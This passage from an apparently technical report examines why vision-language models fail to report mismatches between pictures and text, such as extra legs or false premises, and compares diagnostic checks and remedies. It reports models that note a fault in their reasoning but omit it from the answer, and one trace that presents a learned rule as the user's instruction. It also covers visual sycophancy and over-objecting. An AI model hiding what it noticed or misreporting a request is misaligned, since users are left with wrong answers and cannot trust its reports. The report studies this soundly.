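| Ask neutrally about the detail | "How many legs does this dog have?" | "Five" makes a perception error unlikely. "Four" leaves both a perception error and a utilisation failure possible. |
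| Ask whether anything is wrong | "Is there anything unusual about this dog?" | If the model names the fifth leg, it can find the fault when prompted. It may not have noticed it before. |
| Enlarge the region | Repeat the neutral question with the legs enlarged | A change from "four" to "five" means the original evidence was missing or too faint. |
| Supply the detail in words | "This dog has five legs. Which of its four legs is raised?" | If the model still names a leg without comment, poor perception can't be the only problem. |
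| Read the reasoning trace | Look for the fifth leg in the trace of the original answer | A fifth leg in the trace but not in the answer is direct evidence of forced compliance. |
| Test a matched input | Ask the same questions about a four-legged dog | "Four" and no objection suggest that the earlier results depended on the extra leg. |

The neutral question is a good start, but it directs the model to count the legs, which the original question didn't. A single correct answer can also be luck. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on pictures from Vo and colleagues' set. When they asked how many stripes were on a shoe with four instead of the usual three, the model was right in 2 of 10 runs.

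Asking a model whether anything is wrong both directs its attention and permits it to object. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested how language models classify texts, found that a model's readiness to give a particular answer depends partly on the prompt. A model's bare "yes" is therefore weak evidence that it saw the fault, and it should have to name the fault.

### What enlarging can and can't show

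Zhang and colleagues show with examples why enlarging a picture is useful. They made two changes to the model's weights, which they could apply separately. One made the encoder process a picture as if it were larger. The other built in a counting procedure that favours direct observation over the usual number.

| Picture | Original model | Enlarged view only | Counting procedure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
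| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 runs right | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Car logo with five rings instead of four | 0 of 10 runs right | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |

For the wolf, the larger view increased the number of visual tokens on the legs from 36 to 910. The counting procedure didn't help without the larger view, so the original tokens probably represented the legs too poorly. For the logo, the larger view made no difference, but the procedure worked in two of three runs without it. The original tokens probably contained enough evidence of the fifth ring, so a utilisation failure is more likely.

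These are single pictures with few runs. In the logo test, warning the model against the usual number might simply have led it to guess one more than usual. Testing the same procedure on an ordinary four-ring logo would help rule that out.

The original model gave "four" every time for both pictures, so a consistent wrong answer doesn't reveal the cause.

Enlarging the whole picture is a cleaner test than cropping, because a crop also shows the model where to look and removes the surroundings. Models did better when Vo and colleagues removed the background, so a crop could help by weakening the prior even if the legs were already clear enough in the full picture.

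If enlarging a detail doesn't help, that doesn't prove the model had already encoded it. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models crops and enlarged views of altered details. The better of the two views raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but five of the six open models did worse even with their better view. On counting questions, even the better view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. A model may be unable to use the extra view, or two views of the same object may confuse it.

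### Words, traces and matched pictures

Describing the detail in words removes the need to perceive it, but changes the task to noticing a contradiction between two pieces of text, which is usually easier than comparing text with a picture. The model might also just repeat the text. Telling it that the dog has six legs would test this, because a model that checks the picture should disagree.

A trace may not accurately record what the model perceived. When Qwen3.8-27B counted the rings on the altered logo, it identified the car as an Audi in its trace, then counted "1, 2, 3, 4". It may have been listing the rings it expected instead of counting the ones in the image. In all seven runs with both changes to its weights, the model cited an instruction to trust direct observation in its trace, although the request contained no such instruction. The model can therefore present something it learned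 in training as part of the user's request.

The matched input should differ only in the fault. If an image generator added the fifth leg, the model might react to signs of editing instead of the leg. In one run on the wolf, the model wrote in its trace that the picture might be manipulated or generated by AI. A better control would be a picture of an ordinary dog with one leg redrawn by the same generator.

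Even a well-matched pair can't explain every error. GPT-5 answered only 78.3% of Sun and colleagues' questions correctly when the pictures were unaltered, so some of its errors on the altered pictures were probably unrelated to the alteration.

### Putting the dog's results together

The checks are more informative together than individually. Suppose the model counts four legs on a five-legged dog at the original size and five when the whole picture is enlarged, but counts four on an ordinary dog at both sizes. A perception error is then the best explanation, because the model can use the evidence once the picture is clear enough.

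If enlarging the image doesn't change the model's count, but the model draws five separate boxes when asked to mark every leg, a utilisation failure is more likely. The boxes show that evidence of all five legs can reach the model's output, even though its count doesn't reflect it.

If the model counts five legs when asked neutrally, and its trace for the original question mentions the fifth leg but its answer doesn't, forced compliance becomes the leading explanation. If the trace doesn't mention the fifth leg, the model may not have counted the legs until asked, just as o3 seems not to have checked for missing objects. If the model still names a leg without comment after the user says there are five, compliance becomes more plausible, although the model may also have failed to compare the two numbers.

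### See, Think, Use

Ding and colleagues turned several of these checks into a method called See, Think, Use. It adds two requests per question and doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

In the first request, or probe, the model draws a box around every instance of the object in question. For counting questions, the boxes are right if their number matches the true count. For questions about whether an object is present, the model should draw a box that sufficiently overlaps the object, or no box if the object is absent. A model can recall from training that dogs have four legs, but it has to place each box somewhere in the picture.

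The second probe replaces the picture with a written description. For Vo and colleagues' edited pictures, the description was a sentence giving the correct count. Both main models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, then answered every question correctly, so the questions weren't too hard.

Together, the probes divide wrong answers into three groups:

- *See error*: the boxes are wrong.
- *Think error*: the boxes are right, but the model also fails with the written description.
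- *Seen but not used*: the model passes both probes but answers wrongly from the picture.

They also separate correct answers with right boxes from correct answers with wrong ones, which may be guesses.

On the edited pictures, 69.3% of Qwen's answers were see errors and 26.5% were seen but not used. For InternVL, the figures were 88.6% and 3.6%. However, inaccurate boxes can make perception look worse than it is. On V\*, the test of small objects in large photos, only 0.5% of InternVL's boxes were right, but it answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% without the picture. At least some of the visual evidence must have reached the model.

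### Whether the answer follows the boxes

The measure called USE tests whether an answer changes when the model's own perception changes. The researchers ask the same question about an original picture and an altered one, then compare the boxes and the answers:

USE = (pairs where both the boxes and the answer change) ÷ (all pairs where the boxes change)

If the boxes change on 100 pairs and the answer also changes on 11 of them, USE is 11%. The question is identical for both pictures, so any expectation its wording creates is the same for both. The calculation doesn't require the correct answers.

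The table gives USE at the 256-token limit. The mathematics tests have no picture pairs, so their figures show how often a model answered correctly from the picture when it could also do so from its own description. For natural images, the researchers compared answers based on the model's descriptions instead of boxes.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B, direct answer (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B, boxes first (%) | InternVL3.5-8B, direct answer (%) | InternVL3.5-8B, boxes first (%) |
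|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with an object removed | 92.2 | 99.7 | 78.0 | 99.0 |
| Natural images | 85.0 | – | 67.8 | – |
| MathVerse (geometry) | 81.9 | – | 81.1 | – |
| DynaMath (mathematics) | 90.2 | – | 78.4 | – |
| Edited pictures that contradict a common expectation | 10.9 | 60.9 | 24.6 | 62.3 |

The edited pictures are the clear exception. The boxes often changed when an animal gained a leg, but the answer usually stayed the same. Step-by-step reasoning raised USE only to 13.6% for Qwen and 30.4% for InternVL. Giving the model its own boxes before the question raised USE much more, including from 19.6% to 65.2% for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

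USE doesn't measure accuracy. If the number of boxes changes from four to five and the answer changes from four to seven, the pair still counts as use. With more visual tokens, putting the boxes first raised Qwen's accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%, but InternVL's fell from 10.5% to 7.2%, probably because its boxes were often wrong. When an object was gone from a photo but Qwen still drew a box for it, Qwen was right 46.7% of the time when it answered directly and never right when the box was supplied first.

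The repair also doesn't show that the model uses the picture better, because a list of boxes is text and the model may just be counting the entries.

Ding and colleagues also show why removing the picture can be a misleading check. Qwen gave the usual count for 75.9% of the edited pictures but only 16.6% of the questions without any picture, apparently because recognising the animal triggered an expectation that determined the count. Replacing the edited pictures with grey ones changed 94.6% of its answers, which could be misread as a sign that it was using the visual evidence.

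See, Think, Use separates missing evidence from unused evidence. It doesn't detect forced compliance, because its counting questions contain no false premise for the model to object to. To detect it, researchers would need to add a question with a false premise, such as one about the four legs of a five-legged dog, and check whether the reply mentions the fifth leg.

### How well a model separates faulty from sound inputs

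A high detection rate can be misleading if a model objects to almost everything. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected most false visual premises but also objected to many true ones. Signal detection theory separates how well a model can tell faulty inputs from sound ones and how readily it objects.

The theory assumes that each input produces some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the model objects when that evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives two standard formulas. A hit is an objection to a faulty input.

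d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ (sensitivity), is zero if the model objects to faulty and sound inputs equally often, and rises as the model separates them better. A higher criterion means the model objects less readily.

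Suppose researchers show a model 100 five-legged dogs and 100 ordinary ones. Without a prompt to look for faults, it objects to 10 of the five-legged dogs and 1 ordinary one. When asked whether anything is unusual, it objects to 60 of the five-legged dogs and 22 ordinary ones. It catches six times as many extra legs, but its sensitivity, d′, is about 1.0 in both cases. Its response criterion has fallen from 1.8 to 0.3, so the question has only made it more likely to object to any dog. If it had caught 60 with only 1 false alarm, d′ would have risen to 2.6, which would suggest that the question helped it find the extra leg.

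### MMPCBench's matched pairs

Li and colleagues mainly tested models on faulty inputs, but they also ran seven models on 639 pairs of a faulty question and its original version. Some originals had faults of their own, so the researchers kept only those that two independent validators judged sound.

They report hits and false alarms, but not d′ or the criterion. The last two columns apply the formulas above to their published rates.

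| Model | Faults detected (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 1.25 | 1.94 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 0.94 | 1.68 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3 | 2.03 | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8 | 18.8 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7 | 20.3 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6 | 21.8 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

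Qwen3-VL-235B catches more faults than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but as measured by d′, it is worse at telling faulty inputs from sound ones. For Claude, z is −0.26 for the hit rate and −2.15 for the false-alarm rate, giving a d′ of 1.89. For Qwen, the values are 0.22 and −0.89, giving 1.11. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d′ to score models that compare photos of individual animals, calls a d′ of 1 moderate and 2 strong.

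The difference would matter in ordinary use, where most inputs are sound. If 50 of 1,000 requests were faulty and the rates stayed the same, Qwen would catch about 29 of them and raise 179 false alarms, while Claude would catch about 20 and raise 15. Few of these false alarms would leave the user without an answer, since no model completely refused more than one of the 639 sound questions.

### How far to trust the comparison

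Claude's d′ depends on only about ten false alarms. With 5, it would be about 2.2, and with 20, about 1.6, both still higher than Qwen's. But Claude missed more than half of the faults, and its high score comes entirely from how rarely it objected to inputs without faults. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about a similar problem in an experiment where every model had a hit rate near 100%. A high d′ there could reflect a reluctance to give one of the answers rather than better discrimination.

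The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among faulty inputs as among sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested language models on telling correct answers from incorrect ones and found that this assumption was false for all of them. In the instruction-tuned models, the spread of the evidence for one type of answer was 52% to 63% of the spread for the other.

This affects the comparison because Claude and Qwen object at different rates. Under the equal-variance assumption, Claude would detect about 84% of the faults if it objected to sound inputs as often as Qwen does. If the evidence from sound inputs were only 52% to 63% as spread out as the evidence from faulty ones, Claude would detect about 65% to 70%, still more than Qwen's 58.8%. The two models would be equally sensitive if the ratio were about 38%. A ratio that low can't be ruled out, because MMPCBench combines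 faults of very different difficulty.

Claude's advantage also depends on the assumption that lowering its threshold for objecting would make it flag more additional faulty inputs than sound ones. If it instead added objections at random until it matched Qwen's false-alarm rate, it would catch about 50% of the faults, fewer than Qwen. The published rates give only one point for each model, so we can't tell from them which would happen. Testing both models with several prompts that make objections more or less acceptable would give more points to compare.

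Even a reliable d′ wouldn't measure perception alone, because it can fall if information about a fault is lost anywhere between the image and the answer. A high criterion shows that the model rarely objects, but not that it registered the faults it left out, so it doesn't prove forced compliance either. To locate the loss, researchers could calculate d′ separately for neutral questions, reasoning traces and final answers on the same pairs. If d′ were high for neutral questions but much lower for final answers, poor encoding would be unlikely to explain most of the difference.

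## What makes models report more mismatches, and the cost

A remedy helps only if it acts at the point where a model loses the information about a fault. For example, enlarging the picture won't help if the model has already counted a fifth leg but doesn't mention it. Nor will telling the model it may object if the leg is missing from its visual tokens. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as more computing time, wrong answers to ordinary questions or needless objections.

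### Larger pictures, crops and zooming

Enlarging a picture gives the encoder more visual tokens to represent each detail, though it adds no information. In the 1,024-pixel photo of the six-fingered hand, each finger fills 38% of a token's width in Qwen3-VL. Doubling the photo's width and height raises that to 75% and the number of tokens from 1,024 to 4,096. Quadrupling both makes each finger one and a half tokens wide but takes 16,384 tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the number of tokens.

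Cropping uses fewer tokens. Enlarging a 256-pixel square around the hand to 1,024 pixels makes the fingers just as wide and adds only 1,024 tokens. If software has shrunk the photo to save computing time, a crop from the original file can also recover the lost detail.

Some models can crop the image while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a region, software cuts that region out and enlarges it, and the encoder adds the new visual tokens to the end of the sequence. Unlike the original visual tokens, these come after the question, so the model can use the question when processing them.

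Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether a larger view helps. It corrected the leg count for Zhang and colleagues' wolf but hardly helped with Vo and colleagues' pictures. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it helped the closed models but made most of the open ones worse.

Zooming also helps only if the model does it, and in the right place. On Vo and colleagues' questions, o4-mini usually didn't use its image tools. A question about which leg is raised can prompt a model to enlarge the raised paw, but a crop of one paw can't show that the dog has five legs. Someone looking for small anomalies could instead divide the picture into overlapping tiles and ask the model about each one. That would take at least as much computation as enlarging the whole picture and create many more chances for a false alarm.

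### Training on false captions

Even a model that encodes a detail well may not compare it with the text. Popordanoska and colleagues tried to teach this comparison to two weak models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and mPLUG-Owl-1, using about 15,000 examples made the same way as the CLASH test. For each photo, they used the accurate caption or the false one with equal probability, so that a model couldn't succeed by always objecting. They also tried a larger set of about 30,000 examples, including the ones their automatic quality checks had rejected.

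| Model | Training examples | Reported the contradiction (%) | Correct with accurate captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15,000, filtered | 76.9 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30,000, unfiltered | 51.8 | 88.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl-1 | None | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-1 | 15,000, filtered | 57.5 | 63.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl-1 | 30,000, unfiltered | 50.6 | 75.1 |

With the filtered examples, LLaVA learned to report most of the contradictions and lost less than 2 points on accurate captions. Its accuracy fell much more on ordinary questions about pictures, from 60.8% to 43.9% on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, which tests spatial reasoning. These scores don't show whether LLaVA gave wrong answers or objected to valid questions. mPLUG-Owl-1 improved on both tests, but it started at only 35% and 28%.

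Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing such examples with other training data to build a general-purpose model. That would probably reduce the loss, but they don't report training a model this way.

It is also unclear how well the skill carries over to other mismatches. A language model edited the captions for both training and testing, and edited text can contain telltale wording, as the false premises about film clips did. LLaVA may have partly learned to recognise such wording. Repeating the test without the photos would show how much the wording contributed.

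The CLASH captions with false spatial relations would test transfer well, but the published results cover three other models. The closest direct evidence is discouraging, since in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training on false premises about valid images didn't help a model decline questions about invalid images.

### Guided prompts and training for misleading photos

In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of mismatch, in which a scene looks different from how it physically is. In one photo, a mug full of milk looks upside down because the white surface resembles the bottom of a mug. When asked to put a straw in the mug, a model planned to turn it over first, which would spill the milk. Their test, MSIBench, has 904 photos of such illusions. Each comes with true-or-false and open-ended questions, and 107 also have a practical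 task to plan.

Yang and colleagues divided the models' errors into three kinds. For Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned on, 46% of errors were picking out the wrong evidence, 34% were connecting the evidence wrongly, and 21% were misjudging the layout of the scene. Their guided prompt has the model go through the same stages before it answers, by inspecting the visual evidence, working out how the objects are related, and inferring the physical state of the scene.

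They also fine-tuned five open models on 1,630 exercises in locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions. The exercises weren't specifically about illusions. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task.

| Model | Gain from the prompt | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.0 | – |
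| InternVL3.5-2B | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 15.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | – | 9.9 |

The prompt helped the closed models much more than the open ones, perhaps because a model can follow advice to inspect the evidence only if it can interpret the evidence well. Part of GPT-5.5's gain may come from more reasoning, since raising its reasoning effort to medium without the guided prompt improved its scores by 6 to 9 points.

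Some of the fine-tuning gains also call for caution. Before training, all five models scored below 50%, worse than chance, on the true-or-false questions in the final test. Training that only weakened their tendency to trust appearances could raise these scores without improving their understanding of the scene. The open-ended questions, where the average gain was 13.1 points, are better evidence because a guess is much less likely to be right.

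The training set combined 600 photos from MSIBench with 400 ordinary photos, which were included to preserve the models' general abilities. The final test used the remaining 304 MSIBench photos, so the gains show that the training carried over to new illusions from similar sources, but not that it would help a model catch a false caption or an extra finger. Every test photo contains an illusion, so the test can't show whether the models became too suspicious of ordinary scenes. The main results also don't measure whether the models kept their general abilities.

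### Prompts that invite an objection

Yan and colleagues tried to change what models report without any training. In the first version of their study, they tested six models on instructions with hidden faults, using three prompts:

- *Caution.* A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, told the model to put correctness and helpfulness above compliance, even if that meant questioning the request.
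- *Permission.* The model could either answer or ask one clarifying question, but not both.
- *Requirement.* The model had to ask a clarifying question before doing anything else.

The table shows how often responses dealt with the fault. Under the requirement, a response counted if the model's question was relevant to the fault.

| Model | No extra prompt (%) | Caution (%) | Permission (%) | Asked when permitted (%) | Requirement (%) |
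|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5 | 46.3 | 32.8 | 13.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 50.6 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 22.8 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 64.1 | 49.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 66.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.7 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 46.9 |

The cautious prompt raised every model's overall score, but five of the six models did worse on ambiguous references. GPT-4o gained most on unworkable goals, with a 37-point rise. That category includes many hazards, and the prompt specifically asks for safe information.

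Allowing o3 to ask questions improved its score by only 1.3 points. It rarely asked one, though its questions were almost always relevant. The option should have helped much more if o3 had usually detected the fault and only lacked permission to mention it, so the small gain supports the explanation that o3 often doesn't check for the fault. GPT-4o gained 22.8 points, which fits its tendency to mention faults in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer.

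Yan and colleagues write that every model benefited from permission, but Phi-3.5-Vision's score fell by about 5 points. Their list of gains hides this fall because it compares three of the small models with the wrong starting scores.

### Why 95% overstates the remedy

When o3 and GPT-4o are required to ask a question, they raise almost all the faults in the test. But every instruction in the test has a fault, so the test doesn't measure how many needless questions the requirement would cause. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ordinary requests are faulty. If o3 asked a relevant question about 94.6% of those, it would raise about 47 of the faults, but it would also have to ask a needless question about each of the 950 sound requests.

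A relevant question also doesn't prove that the model noticed anything. If a user says to turn off "the computer", "Which computer do you mean?" is a natural question even for a model that hasn't noticed that the photo shows two laptops. GPT-4o's results suggest that this affects scores. When asked directly whether a page contained a contradiction, it recognised only 28.7% of the contradictions. Yet to score 96.3% overall under the requirement, it must have received credit for its questions on at least 91% of them. The direct question may underestimate what GPT-4o can detect, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

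Scoring for the requirement also ends when the model asks its question, so it doesn't show whether the model would answer better after the user replied. A fairer test would pair each faulty instruction with a sound one about the same picture, count the needless questions, and continue to the final answer.

### More reasoning effort

More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check the picture and to include what it finds in its answer. In MMPCBench, Li and colleagues found that raising one model's reasoning effort reduced the share of faults it noted in its reasoning but left out of its answer from 27% to 19%. However, most of the faults that models missed in that benchmark never appeared in their reasoning. The user also pays for the extra reasoning on every request, including those with no fault.

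On MSIBench, more reasoning effort had inconsistent effects. GPT-5.5 did better on all three kinds of task at medium effort. At the highest setting, its planning score rose further, from 49.5% to 57.0%, but its score on open-ended questions fell from 59.6% to 55.8%. Extended reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores on all three kinds of task, though the largest drop, 5.6 points on planning, was only six of the 107 planning tasks.

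Yang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can distract the model from the scene by introducing unnecessary assumptions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Feeding the internal signal back into the answer

A more direct approach is to detect signs of a fault in the hidden states and make an objection more likely. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with the multiple-choice questions about film clips. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states from 500 of the 2,000 questions to estimate the probability that the premise was false. For the other questions, they used this estimate to raise the scores of the two options that reject the premise, just before the model chose its answer:

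new score = old score + gate × (s × gap + δ)

The gap is how far the better rejection option trails the best ordinary answer. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated probability. The researchers tuned the settings s and δ and corrected for any bias toward one rejection option over the other.

They measured the result with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true premises and on false ones. The table gives average gains for the eight open models. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

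| Limit on the loss for true premises | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) | Gain on false premises (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.4 | About 11 |
| 3 points | 9.9 | 20 to 23 |
| No limit (actual loss about 13 points) | 15.0 | About 43 |

Balanced accuracy gives true and false premises equal weight, but false ones are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 questions had a false premise, the version with the 3-point limit would catch 10 or 11 more of them, but could answer up to 29 fewer of the other 950 correctly. That may be worthwhile where a missed fault is dangerous, but not for casual questions.

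Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, in seven of the eight models, the adjustment makes rejection more likely without improving perception. The gate never closes completely, so even when the network rates a premise as certainly true, the rejection options still get between 12% and 46% of the boost. The exception, Qwen3-Omni, had been rejecting too many true premises, and correcting its bias toward the rejection options improved its accuracy on both kinds of question.

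As with the probes, the wording of the questions may account for part of the gain. Basing the same adjustment on a text-only classifier would show how much the hidden states add. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a ready-made option for objecting, so it would need changes to work in ordinary conversation.

### Declining to answer

Hong and Quan used their measurements with black pictures to decide when a model should decline to answer. For each question, they looked at how strongly the model registered the missing picture (LAD) and how much the picture changed its predictions (VNS). They ranked cases of perceptual blindness by LAD, language shortcuts by VNS, and the rest by the sum of the two. The model then answered only the highest-scoring half of the questions.

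On average, accuracy on the answered half was 4.7 points higher than on the full set. Ranking by VNS alone gave a gain of 4.1 points, so most of the benefit came from that one measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the most, rising from 72.1% to 81.6%. Pixtral-12B, the model with the highest rate of visual sycophancy, lost 0.7 points.

Even with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rule removes more right answers than wrong ones. The model answered 721 of 1,000 questions correctly. Declining half of the questions removed 313 right answers and 187 wrong ones, leaving 408 right and 92 wrong. Declining to answer also doesn't report a mismatch, because the user still doesn't know what is wrong with the picture or the question.

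### Two failed attempts at preference training

Hong and Quan also tried training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. In their first attempt, they used 3,087 pairs. The preferred response in each pair was the model's response to the real picture, and the other was its response to a black picture. The model's accuracy fell by 1 point, and the share of black pictures for which it made up an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

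They conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to use the picture better. The choice of training pairs is a more likely cause. They chose the pairs from cases that their old, faulty rule had labelled as visual sycophancy. On the main test, about 65% of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B cases with that label were refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most taught the model to avoid saying that the picture was blank.

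In the second attempt, successful step-by-step reasoning was preferred over made-up answers. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points because the model became too cautious when asked whether an object was present.

These failures are weak evidence against preference training in general, because the first attempt used badly chosen examples and the second had too few cases in which a confident answer was right.

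### Matching the remedy to the failure

A user who can only change the picture and the prompt should start with the picture, because no prompt can recover a detail that isn't in the visual tokens. Once the picture is clear enough, the best remedy depends on what the model does with the detail.

| Behaviour | Remedy to try first | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the detail only when the picture is larger | More resolution, or a crop from the original | Computing time, and faults outside the crop |
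| The model marks every leg but gives the usual number | Have it locate the items before it counts | Errors carried over from wrong boxes |
| The model describes both the picture and the text correctly but doesn't compare them | Name the statements to compare, or train it on contradictions mixed with ordinary tasks | Lower accuracy on ordinary questions |
| The model finds the fault only when asked to check | Add a specific check, such as whether each object in the instruction is present | Longer replies and false alarms |
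| The reasoning mentions the fault but the answer doesn't | Tell it to list any discrepancies in the final answer | Needless objections |

Nobody has tested all of these remedies on the same models and inputs, so the table lists remedies to try but does not rank them. The remedies can also work against each other. Adding a cautious prompt to a model whose training already encourages objections could make it question almost everything, while raising the threshold for objecting could hide the benefit of a clearer image.

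For important tasks, a separate check may be better than making the model more likely to object in general. Before a robot picks up a pan, for example, its software could send the model a second request, asking only whether the pan is there and where. This would add one request per instruction, and the robot would need to stop and ask the user only if the answer was no.
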